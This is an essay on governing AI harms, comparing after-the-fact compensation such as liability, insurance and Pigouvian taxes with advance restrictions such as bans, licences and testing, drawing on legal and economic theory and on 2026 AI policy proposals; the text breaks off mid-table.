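# Compensating for AI Harms After the Fact Versus Restricting the Activity Itself

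## Two ways to govern a dangerous activity

When an activity is useful but dangerous to bystanders, a society can allow it and make someone pay for the damage, or limit it before any damage occurs. Lawyers call the first approach ex post (after the fact) compensation, which the injurer, an insurer or the state pays to the people harmed. The second, ex ante (before the fact) restriction, covers bans, licences, tests, caps and pauses. American law has used both approaches on cement plants.

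In the 1960s several landowners near Albany sued the Atlantic Cement Company over dirt, smoke and vibration from its plant. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals agreed that the plant was a nuisance. Under the rule New York courts had followed until then, that finding would have closed the plant. They had once ordered a million-dollar pulp mill to stop polluting a stream even though the farmer downstream had lost very little. But Atlantic had invested more than $45 million in its plant and employed over 300 people there, while the trial court had put the neighbours' total permanent losses at $185,000. The judges therefore told the lower court to order the plant to stop, but to lift the order once the company had paid for all past and future damage.

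The judges added that cleaning up the air in general was a job for government, and in 1977 Congress chose to restrict new plants in advance. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to start building a major source of air pollution, in the areas the provision covers, without a permit. Major sources include any Portland cement plant that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant in a year. The applicant must show that the plant will not push air pollution past set limits, use the best available control technology and agree to monitoring. Neighbours who object can speak at a public hearing before the permit is issued, but the permit gives them no compensation.

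Governments face the same choice over AI in 2026. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Europe's strict product-liability rules start on 9 December, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for tougher regulation in June. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's labour effects "are not enough". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists mandatory safety testing among his proposals.

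### Costs that fall on outsiders

Atlantic Cement paid for its limestone, fuel and labour, and had to recover those costs from its customers. Before the lawsuit it paid nothing for the dust on its neighbours' land. The dust was an externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou described how a person serving a paying customer can incidentally harm others who have no practical way to make him pay. His examples included factory smoke, which cost townspeople money through extra washing, damaged vegetables and daytime lighting, and motor cars, which wore out the roads. An owner who counts only his own costs will produce more than he would if he counted everyone's. Benefits can also reach people who don't pay for them. A lighthouse helps ships that pay no toll, and Pigou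 thought the most important case was scientific research, because its discoveries spread beyond those who paid for it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, places frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in the same category. A developer earns the revenue from a new model, while third parties bear part of the risk, including the risk that terrorists use the model to build a biological weapon.

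Pigou did not count every loss, though. When a better machine undercuts an old one, the old machine's owner loses money, and some writers wanted the newcomer to answer for that loss. Pigou called this a fallacy, because customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. He was writing about machine owners, not workers, and a worker who never finds another job is a harder case. Still, his argument distinguishes a job lost to AI from cement dust on a neighbour's roof. The dust means that cement is too cheap, but the lost job may not mean that anything has the wrong price. If it doesn't, the case for compensating the worker has to rest on the unfairness of her bearing the loss from a change that benefited others.

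### Four instruments

Governments have four main ways to deal with activities that harm others. Liability lets victims sue the injurer for compensation. Insurance spreads the loss by collecting premiums from many people or firms and paying out when one of them suffers or causes harm. A Pigouvian tax is a charge on each unit of the activity equal to the harm that unit does to others. Restriction limits the activity itself, through a ban, a licence or a test that a product must pass.

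They differ in when they act, and in whether they set a price or a limit.

| Instrument | When it acts | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | A price, fixed by a court |
| Insurance | Premium before, payout after | A price, fixed by the insurer |
| Pigouvian tax | While the activity goes on, before anyone proves harm | A price, fixed by the state |
| Ban, licence or test | Before the harm | A limit |

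The tax shares one feature with the permit and another with the court's award. It applies before any neighbour has shown a loss, as the permit does, but like the award it forbids nothing, so a factory that owes $50 on every ton of dust may emit as many tons as it can afford. Pigou pointed to special taxes on alcohol and to the British petrol duty, which went towards the roads that motorists wore out. But he did not think prices were enough where many people's choices interact, as when landowners build a town plot by plot. In such cases he wanted an authority with the power to limit how much they build and how high.

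Weil has a useful test for choosing between a tax and liability, which is whether it is easier to measure what an activity adds to the risk or to trace a harm to its source. Every ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to climate change, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter, so climate change calls for a tax rather than lawsuits. He expects the reverse for AI, because nobody can say how much a particular training run adds to the world's risk, but a court can often work out whose system hurt someone.

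Real policies can mix the two approaches in the table. Weil suggests that legislatures require developers to buy liability insurance, in amounts that grow with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not release the system. The insurer's price would then work as a licence, and Weil admits that the scheme is a bit of a hybrid. A limit can also come after the harm has begun. Judge Jasen, who dissented in the cement case, wanted to give Atlantic 18 months to stop the dust, after which the court would halt the discharge if the company had failed.

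### Property, liability and inalienability

Before the state can protect a right, someone has to decide whether a factory has a right to emit dust or its neighbours have a right to clean air. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) call such a right an entitlement. Their article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguishes three rules the state can use to protect it.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must get the holder's consent and pay a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right if they pay a value that a court or other official body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the right, even to a willing buyer. One house can come under all three rules. Its owner can refuse an ordinary buyer, must accept the official price if the government takes the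 land for public use, and cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law so often does without consent, even though it sounds like the fairest of these approaches. They imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. A nearby town has 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 to turn the tract into a park. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everyone better off. But the sale may never happen, because each owner can hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and each citizen can pretend not to care about parks and hope that the others will pay. If an official sets the price, the park goes ahead. Getting consent is even harder for accidents, because a driver would have to find every pedestrian in advance and buy the right to injure them.

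If bargaining took no time or money, the parties could reach an efficient result whoever held the right at the start. Economists trace this point to Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Bargaining with 10,000 neighbours takes a great deal of both. Calabresi and Melamed note that an order to stop polluting will probably stand when there are that many neighbours, even if the pollution is worth more to the polluter than clean air is to all of them together. A rule that requires consent therefore becomes a ban when there are too many people to ask, as there would be for the developer of an AI system that could harm anyone on earth.

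They also explain when to forbid a sale altogether. If the harm to third parties is so large that no buyer would pay a charge equal to it, setting up a system to calculate the charge is a waste, and the state may as well forbid the sale. If nobody can put an acceptable figure on the harm, as when a man sells himself into slavery and others cannot bear to see it, the state has to ignore the harm or forbid the sale. They thought a general ban on pollution unrealistic, but they saw a case for limits on its level, partly because later generations might inherit irreversible damage. The cement permit is closest to this kind of rule, since a developer cannot avoid the limits by paying off the neighbours.

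Restriction can also be combined with compensation paid by the victims to the party causing the harm. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal, dirties a rich district, employs poor workers and sells to poor customers. Having to pay damages might close the factory, which would hurt its workers. They suggest instead letting the homeowners force the factory to switch to cleaner coal, provided the homeowners pay for the switch. They concede that working out who owes what would be hard.

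### How carefully, and how much

Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) compared the incentives each form creates. The comparison depends on the difference between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do.

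Negligence and strict liability both give a driver a reason to drive carefully, but only strict liability also gives him a reason to drive less. Suppose he always takes due care, but each trip still has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian at a cost of $20,000, so each trip costs pedestrians $2 on average. He values the trip to work at $30 and an aimless evening drive at $1. A careful driver owes nothing under negligence, so he makes both trips, though the evening drive does more harm than good. Under strict liability, he expects to pay $2 per trip, so he skips the evening drive.

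Liability rules affect the amount of business activity through prices. In Shavell's taxi example, careful drivers owe nothing for accidents under negligence, so competition keeps fares below the full cost of the rides and passengers take too many. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of accidents and passengers take fewer rides.

Shavell assumed courts that cost nothing to run, and even so found no perfect rule once victims' behaviour matters too. Drivers drive the right amount only if they bear the whole loss, and pedestrians walk the right amount only if they bear the whole loss as well. A payment from one to the other cannot do both. (A tax can, at least in principle, because the driver pays the treasury and the pedestrian still has a reason to watch the road.)

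Judges could in theory consider the amount of an activity when deciding whether someone took reasonable care, but Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that they rarely do. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether a company used established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. If that is right, negligence law will do little about the decision to build, which is the one that worries people most.

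### Repairing the loss and deterring the injurer

A payment after harm can be meant to compensate the victim, to give the injurer a reason to avoid causing the harm, or both.

Suppose a factory's dust costs its neighbours $100,000 a year, and a filter costing $40,000 a year would cut that to $10,000. If the state pays the neighbours $100,000 out of general taxation, they are fully compensated, but the factory has no reason to buy the filter. Society then bears $100,000 a year in costs instead of the $50,000 it would bear with the filter. If the state instead taxes the factory for the full amount of the harm, the factory would pay $100,000 a year without the filter and $50,000 with it, including the remaining tax, so it buys the filter. The neighbours still lose $10,000 a year, which the tax revenue would cover.

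Strict liability both gives the factory a reason to buy the filter and compensates the neighbours. The factory faces the same choice between $100,000 and $50,000, and it pays the neighbours for the $10,000 of harm that remains with the filter. Under negligence, the factory has a reason to buy the filter if a court thinks that reasonable care includes it, but the neighbours bear the remaining $10,000 loss. Insurance can remove the incentive. If the factory's premium is the same with or without the filter, the neighbours are compensated but the factory doesn't buy the filter. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging at least $40,000 less to factories that have filters.

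In the cement case, the majority thought that the risk of having to pay permanent damages would push cement companies to look for cleaner methods. Jasen answered that once Atlantic had paid, its incentive to clean up would be gone. The majority was right about a company planning its next plant, which can save money on future damages by building a cleaner one. Jasen was right about Atlantic, which had to pay only once for all the dust it would ever make and could not get any of that money back by installing a better filter afterwards.

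Weil draws on the same distinction in rejecting the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, as a model for AI. The act caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, requires them to insure up to the cap and leaves the public to bear any losses above it. Weil thinks that makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to make developers fear the worst case, a cap removes the liability that matters, which is liability for the largest losses.

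Damages can also deter harms that money cannot repair. Shavell uses restaurants to show that strict liability works even when customers misjudge the danger. A diner who underrates the risk of food poisoning still pays a price that includes that risk, and the restaurant compensates him if he falls ill. In a footnote, Shavell limits this result to harms that money can make good. A diner who underrates the risk of dying will eat out more often than he would if he judged it correctly, whatever the restaurant has to pay afterwards.

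## Which harms money can repair

Money obviously can't compensate Shavell's diner who dies of food poisoning, since nobody can pay him. It is harder to explain why governments also forbid injuries that money could repair. A court can award damages for a broken arm, yet the state still prosecutes the attacker. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid any act if the person who does it fully compensates the victims.

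Nozick asked when a state may stop people from doing risky things without violating their rights. By his definition, a payment fully compensates a victim if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act, assuming she takes reasonable steps to limit the loss. Someone who wrecks her car owes her the cost of renting another, but not a year's wages that she lost by refusing to rent one. In his terms, forbidding an act means imposing a penalty on top of the compensation.

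### Why forbid an act that victims could be paid for

Some wrongdoers escape. Let G be what a wrongdoer gains and p the chance that the authorities catch him. If they do, he must compensate the victim (C), go through the ordeal of arrest and trial (D) and pay what it cost to find and try him (E). He expects to come out ahead whenever

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose a fraudster steals $10,000 with a cloned voice, and the police catch one such fraudster in ten. If he has to return the money when caught, he still keeps $9,000 on average, so the fraud is worthwhile unless capture costs him more than another $90,000. The state therefore has to add a fine or a prison term to compensation. This reason for punishment applies to people who can hide, so it doesn't justify treating an AI company with a known address more harshly than a restaurant, unless the company can conceal its part in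 the harm.

Nozick argued that the public has an interest in stopping some harmful acts altogether, even if victims are compensated, because of the fear the acts cause. A man who hears that a neighbour slipped outside a house, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think the money well worth the injury. But if a stranger warns him that he may break the man's arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will probably spend the month afraid. The stranger could also compensate a person he attacks for their fear, but people who were just as afraid and were not attacked would get nothing. A warning that someone may take the man's car and pay for all the inconvenience would not frighten him in the same way.

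Nozick saw weak points in this argument. People would have little to fear if the duty to pay already deterred nearly all attacks, and they might get used to dangers they had grown up with. For AI, the larger problem is that people's fear is a poor measure of danger. A model release that adds a one-in-a-million chance of an engineered epidemic would frighten nobody. If a hundred developers each made one such release a month, together they would add about a one-in-800 chance every year, and no single developer would be responsible for the public's fear. Nozick thought it needlessly strict to ban every act in a group like this, since some could go ahead safely. But someone would have to choose which ones, and he admitted that a society with no central authority had no obvious way to do it, which is close to the case for a licensing agency.

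Nozick argued that letting someone act first and pay only full compensation later divides the gains from a deal in an unfair and arbitrary way. Suppose an illustrator would have let an AI company copy her drawings for as little as $200, and the company would have paid up to $1,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the company may copy first and compensate later, full compensation is $200, and the company keeps the other $800 of benefit. A court could try to award the price the two would have agreed on, but Nozick thought the best way to discover that price was to let them negotiate.

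The same complaint applies to the Albany cement case, since Atlantic would surely have paid its neighbours more than their losses to keep the plant open. But the complaint is about the size of the payment, so a larger payment would answer it. It is a reason to ask illustrators for permission, where they are easy enough to find, but it has little bearing on an epidemic.

Nozick opposed forbidding everything that victims have not agreed to in advance, because people would live with the threat of punishment for accidents and because consent is often impossible when nobody knows who the victim will be. With a risky act, the state has three options. It can forbid the act, make the actor pay the people he injures, or make him pay everyone he puts at risk. Nozick considered paying everyone the fairest, but he thought working out each payment would be enormously costly. Charles Fried had suggested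 a simpler arrangement, in which people accept ordinary risks from one another in exchange for the freedom to impose them. Nozick objected that children who die from those risks never get that freedom. Frontier AI also fits Fried's exchange badly, because a few developers impose a risk on billions of people who impose nothing comparable in return.

Nozick described a way to pay people for a risk of death. If the law promises money to the estate of anyone an activity kills, each person can sell that claim while alive. With a one in 100,000 chance of death and a $10 million award, the claim is worth at most $100. That is far from full compensation for the person who dies, but everyone might accept the arrangement beforehand. It cannot work for human extinction, because no company would buy a claim that comes due only when the company, the court and the debtor no longer exist.

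Some people who impose risks could never pay for the harm they might cause. Nozick worried about forbidding them to act, because many would never hurt anyone. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without an accident, and Nozick thought that the people made safer by banning him from driving might owe him something towards taxis. But he did not think neighbours owed anything to a factory owner who wanted to save money with a dangerous process and whom they stopped from using it. A developer whose model a regulator blocks looks more like the factory owner.

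### Replacing what someone lost

Nozick set aside the question of which injuries no payment can repair. *Theories of compensation* (2010, first published in 1989), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, approaches it by separating two things that people call compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives someone another way to pursue the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation offers a different satisfaction of equal value, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone whose husband has died.

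An economist may think a cruise fully compensates a widow for her husband's death if it leaves her as satisfied as before. Goodin answers that the cruise moves her into a life she did not choose. People do sell irreplaceable things, as painters sell their paintings, but they choose to. Getting an excellent price does not excuse someone who sells your house without your consent.

Actual compensation schemes mostly follow Goodin's distinction. In the late 1970s, researchers at Oxford studied 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain, suffering or lost faculties. The rest replaced lost income or covered extra expenses.

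Goodin concludes that people who suffer an irreplaceable loss should get whatever help money can provide, but that the prospect of paying them does not justify causing the loss. It may be right to give £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but it would be wrong to use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. In an example Goodin borrows, a woman might spend $5,000 on treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which suggests that she values a healthy breast at $100,000. She might still insure only her medical bills, because the insurer's money would not restore the breast. People can therefore buy far less insurance against an irreparable harm than preventing it is worth to them, so a small market for insurance against AI disasters would not show that people care little about such disasters.

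Irreplaceable losses do not always rule a project out. When planners surveyed residents who might have to move for a third London airport, 8% said that no price would be enough. Goodin accepts that a government might still decide to build the airport, but says it cannot tell those residents that the money leaves them no grounds for complaint. *The Irreplaceability of Place* (Madock, 2021) goes further, arguing that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail for islanders who lose their homeland to climate change, and that offering them other satisfactions in its place may even add to the harm.

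### Six conditions

Nozick's definition of full compensation and Goodin's distinction imply that compensation can repair a harm only if the victim is alive and identifiable, someone can prove what caused the loss, and money can offset that loss.

Legal scholars disagree about how hard it is to prove liability for harm caused by an AI system. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque models and long chains of developers undermine the usual tests of fault and cause. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), think the opacity matters less than people suppose, because a court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably or its product had a defective design without knowing why a model produced a particular output. Their argument seems right for a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, but it helps less when it is unclear whether the person would have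 come to harm anyway, as may be the case after a suicide.

The payer must also have enough assets. A company that owes more than it owns is judgment-proof, which means it cannot pay in full, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Victims also need access to a working legal system. Nozick pointed out that nobody will sue over a harm that costs each person 20 cents, even if it costs the country tens of millions of dollars.

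Compensation is also harder to get when a harm crosses borders. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Before judging the claim, a court would have had to decide which country's courts and laws applied. In another example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer is also responsible. A patient in a country with weak courts and little insurance may get nothing from either company.

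Finally, the harm must be reversible. A payment can settle a loss that has stopped growing, like the dust damage that the Albany court compensated with a single permanent award, but not an epidemic that is still spreading. Compensation also relies on learning from accidents, because a high award leads other companies to change what they do. If the harm cannot be undone, society may not get another chance to apply the lesson.

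AI harms meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Living, identifiable victim | Provable cause | Loss money can offset | Payer with enough assets | Legal system within reach | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of creative work | Yes | Often | Mostly | Usually | Usually | Mostly |
| Displacement | Yes | Hard for any one worker | Income yes, purpose doubtful | The state | Only through a public scheme | Often |
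| Inequality | Much of the population | Partly | Mostly | The state, while it can tax | Through the tax system | While voters can change the law |
| Fraud and cyberattack | Usually | Attacker hard to trace | Mostly | Rarely the attacker | Attacker often abroad | Mostly |
| Suicide after chatbot use | Only the family | Disputed | No | Usually | Usually | No |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Only survivors | Perhaps | Property yes, deaths no | Not for the full loss | Under strain | Partly |
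| Concentration of power | Whole population | Perhaps | No | The new rulers, who may refuse | Perhaps not independent | Perhaps not |
| Loss of control | Depends on scale | Perhaps | Partly | Unlikely | Depends on scale | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No | No | No | No |

If a harm fails one of the six conditions, payment does not settle the matter, but it doesn't follow that the state should ban the activity. Societies allow cars, mines and railways even though they kill people. Nozick thought mining and trains were valuable enough to allow, although the risk to a passer-by can be at least as great as in a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers. A suicide fails two of the conditions outright, but damages can still support the family and push a chatbot company to change its product.

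Money may also mean less to the family if nobody admits a wrong. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* (on compensation as moral repair and as a justification of risks), distinguishes payments that express regret from payments that only restore a loss. An insurer's cheque is likely only to restore the loss.

### Lost work

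Economists can measure the earnings that displaced workers lose, and a government can replace some or all of them. The dispute is over what else a job provides. Under Goodin's distinction, whether money can make up for the loss depends on why the person worked. If AI took over the jobs of two translators, and one had worked only for the pay, a basic income equal to her pay would replace her means completely. If the other loved translating, a basic income would leave him as rich as before but without the work he wanted to do.

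Amodei accepts much of this. In his June essay he wrote that people need meaning, purpose and agency as well as an income, and that these matter more in the end. He does not think policy can supply them directly, though it can allow more time by slowing job losses and supporting people who lose income. He is optimistic about the outcome, because people still devote their lives to chess or climbing mountains even though machines can do both better. But most of those people either have another income or are among the few who get paid for it. A translator who lost work to AI would have to find both money and purpose elsewhere.

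Anthropic (2026) took a similar position in its *Economic Policy Framework*, published the same month. It called financial support necessary but insufficient, and focused on it because it is the easier of the two problems. One of its proposals, wage insurance, comes close to means-replacing compensation because it tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse one. The translator still has to find work he cares about, but he has an incentive to look for it. Wage insurance works only if there are other jobs, and AI might make that untrue.

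A job may also give people political power. Workers can strike, and governments depend on the taxes workers pay. A basic income replaces the wage but gives its recipients nothing to withhold, so they would be in a weaker position than a union if they disagreed with the government about the size of the payment. But pensioners can't strike either, and politicians still compete for their votes. So votes may be enough protection, as long as elections still decide who governs.

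Nozick would have resisted treating displacement as a wrong. He allowed the state to forbid an act only if it crossed the boundary of someone's rights, and on most views nobody has a right to keep customers who prefer a cheaper rival. This argument, like Pigou's about outdated machines, is compatible with paying the workers, but through taxes and public programmes instead of lawsuits.

### Inequality and the power to redistribute

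Money seems well suited to repairing inequality, because money is what people lack, but a government has to be able to collect it. Anthropic points out that taxes on labour are substantially higher than taxes on capital, so governments collect a smaller share of the economy when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40, and the state taxes workers at 30% and owners at 15%. The state collects $24, or 24% of the economy. If AI raises output to $150 but workers receive only $45, the state collects about $29, or under 20%.

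In this example the state has more money than before, which supports Amodei's view that fast growth should provide a tax base for sharing the gains. It also has many more people to support, so it would have to raise taxes on owners, who would by then be much richer. Amodei warns that the economy could get stuck in rapid growth and extreme inequality. He also notes that companies such as the East India Company grew strong enough to take on some of the powers of states. If owners of AI gained that kind of influence, they could block the taxes meant to compensate everyone else.

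Compensation for inequality may work only if the government sets it up early. Anthropic proposes giving every American a capital account, which AI companies could help fund with their own shares. It wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible, because they take years to grow. Unlike with compensation after a harm, people would own part of the gains from the start and would not need to win a political fight to get them later. The company admits that slow-growing accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

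### Disasters of middling size

Money could repair part of the harm from some AI catastrophes, although people often talk as if they were all beyond repair. Suppose criminals used an AI system to shut down hospitals and power stations in several countries for a week, killing 500 people and costing €50 billion. Money could not compensate the dead, but most victims would still be alive, much of the damage would be lost trade, the courts would still work, and governments could tighten the rules afterwards.

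Tran considers existing compensation schemes for harms that are hard to handle through ordinary lawsuits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes paid people with vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, even in conflict zones. For nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. These total €1.5 billion, or 3% of the loss in the example, so an AI fund on the same scale would leave victims uncompensated for almost all of that loss.

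Tran sees other difficulties in copying these schemes. A nuclear reactor has one obvious operator, while responsibility for an AI system may be shared by a model developer, a small company that adapted the model and the business that used it. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. State funding would let private companies keep the profits while the public covered the losses, and their products, unlike vaccines, are not clearly a public good. Tran finds state backing easier to defend where the government took part in or benefited from the risky activity.

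Tran still favours building better compensation systems, because no set of rules can foresee every harm that will appear once people use a system. That is a good reason to have both rules and compensation, but not to rely on compensation alone, because nobody can choose the size of a disaster in advance. A model that helps criminals shut down power for a week might help them do it for three months, and a developer that releases it accepts both possibilities.

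### Two proposals for sorting

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), the legal scholar Kyle Logue sorts harms to decide who should pay for them. He proposes that companies pay for all physical injuries arising from their AI systems, even when the companies are not at fault, if three conditions hold.

- The company is the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply and that liability can influence.
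- Consumers have little reason to avoid the danger themselves. Their health insurers, for example, do not charge them more for using a risky AI product.
- The risk that remains after everyone takes care strikes people separately, so that insurers can cover it.

Logue thinks that self-driving cars, medical AI and robots meet all three conditions. He would replace lawsuits over the injuries they cause with a federal scheme like workers' compensation, in which officials award fixed benefits. Financial advice fails the last condition. If the stock market falls, everyone who followed an AI adviser loses money at the same time, and the adviser could not have prevented the fall. Logue would hold the adviser liable for careless advice or botched trades, but not for losses caused by the market.

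Most of the worst AI harms would also fail Logue's last condition. An engineered epidemic or mass unemployment would harm many people at once. Even self-driving cars might not fit as well as he hopes, because a single faulty software update could make thousands of them crash in the same week. His test shows where automatic payment is likely to work, but not whether the state should forbid the activities that fail it, since he is choosing among forms of liability. Abraham and Sharkey, with a similar aim, argue that no single rule can cover all AI, and that courts and legislatures should use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special statutes for different uses.

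Amodei's proposal includes both restriction and payment. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic (2026) explained in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which accompanied his essay, that it chose these risks because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. These criteria overlap with the conditions that determine whether money can repair a harm, especially reversibility.

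Anthropic would apply the rules only to large developers, which it defines by the computing power of their models and by revenue or research spending. It leaves open how a regulator should enforce them. Options include fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that the regulator might have to go to court for each remedy, to prevent abuse. A developer that followed the rules would still be liable under state law if its model hurt someone, so these restrictions would not replace lawsuits.

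Concentration of power is not among the four risks, although it fails most of the conditions for compensation. Amodei addresses it separately by proposing limits on what governments and companies may do. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying bulk personal data for surveillance, and give anyone facing official action access to AI as capable as the government's. Testing models before release could not replace these limits, because the danger comes from who controls a model and what the law lets them do with it.

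Amodei mainly proposes paying workers displaced by AI. He mentions a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also committed $200 million, with few details. That sum would give $20,000 each to 10,000 workers, so governments would have to pay for anything larger.

Anthropic's plan for unemployment combines payments with possible limits on how fast workers are displaced. At about 5% unemployment, it recommends capital accounts, wage insurance and training. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support people who had used them up. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the company would consider a basic income and new taxes. If disruption reached the level it expects with 10% unemployment and outran the economy's ability to adapt, the company says it would also support government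 rules to slow displacement. It wants those rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

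## Economic models of liability and safety rules

Anthropic wants regulators to test frontier models before release and developers to remain open to lawsuits afterwards. That leaves open how much each should do, a general question economists studied long before current AI systems existed. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the people creating a risk know more about it than the authorities, whether they could pay for all the harm, whether they might never face a suit, and what each system costs to run. He thought that societies, broadly viewed, had chosen sensibly between the two by these standards.

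### Applying the four tests to a frontier developer

Liability lets whoever creates the risk decide which precautions to take. A company that expects to pay for its accidents compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a regulator doesn't need to know these figures, as it would to write a safety rule. Liability therefore has the advantage when the company knows much more than the regulator, as a frontier developer usually does. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, gives this as a reason for its model bill on product liability, noting that developers hold the training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

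Developers know more than regulators about their systems, but this advantage is smaller for the worst risks. Whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a biological weapon depends partly on facts about weapons that governments keep secret, and nobody has experience of a large-scale loss of control over AI. A law can also narrow the gap by making developers hand over their test results. The developer's better knowledge is therefore a reason to use liability for everyday faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files, but only a weak reason to use it for catastrophes.

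Whether a developer can pay for a harm depends on the harm's size. A developer with $100 billion in assets can pay for deleted files, a data breach or a wrongful death, but not for an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. For a harm of that size, the developer's inability to pay is a strong reason for regulation.

Victims may also never sue, or may sue and lose. They may not know that an AI system was involved in their loss, or the harm may appear years later. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to the businesses that build on their models, which have little ability to test them. Such a contract doesn't bind an injured third party, but it can leave the smaller company paying for the harm.

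English law has a gap in liability that matters more for new kinds of harm. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A developer could therefore escape liability for harms that surprise everyone. It would have a harder time arguing that a biological attack or a loss of control was unforeseeable, since developers have warned about both for years. On balance, the chance that developers escape liability is a reason to regulate harms that are diffuse, delayed or truly novel, but only a weak reason not to rely on liability for the rest.

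Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator must also check companies that would never have hurt anyone. That is a good reason not to license every shop that uses a chatbot. But only a few companies build frontier models. A regulator employing 300 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or $30 million for each of five developers. That would be a lot to spend on preventing wrong refund advice, but very little to spend on preventing even a small chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

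### A billion-dollar precaution that the developer declines

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause will take too many risks and too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both.

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $500 million a year would cut the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm falls from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society, twice what it costs.

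Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable but has assets of $100 billion. It expects to lose $200 million a year without the precaution (0.2% of $100 billion) and $100 million with it. The precaution would cost $500 million and reduce its expected loss by only $100 million, so the developer declines it, even if nobody at the company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

In general, if h is the harm, y the injurer's assets and p(x) the chance of an accident when it spends x on care, society wants the x that minimises

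x + p(x) × h,

while an injurer whose assets are less than h picks the x that minimises

x + p(x) × y.

A precaution that cuts the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth 0.1% of y to the developer. That equals the $500 million cost when y is $500 billion, so a developer with more than $500 billion would buy the precaution. The developer doesn't need the full $1 trillion because the precaution costs much less than the expected harm it prevents. If the precaution cost $900 million, it would still be worth buying for society, but only a developer with more than $900 billion would buy it.

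Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution saves it the whole $200 million instead of half. The developer still declines to take the precaution, but the asset level at which it would agree falls to $250 billion.

| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it spend $500 million? |
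|---|---|---|---|
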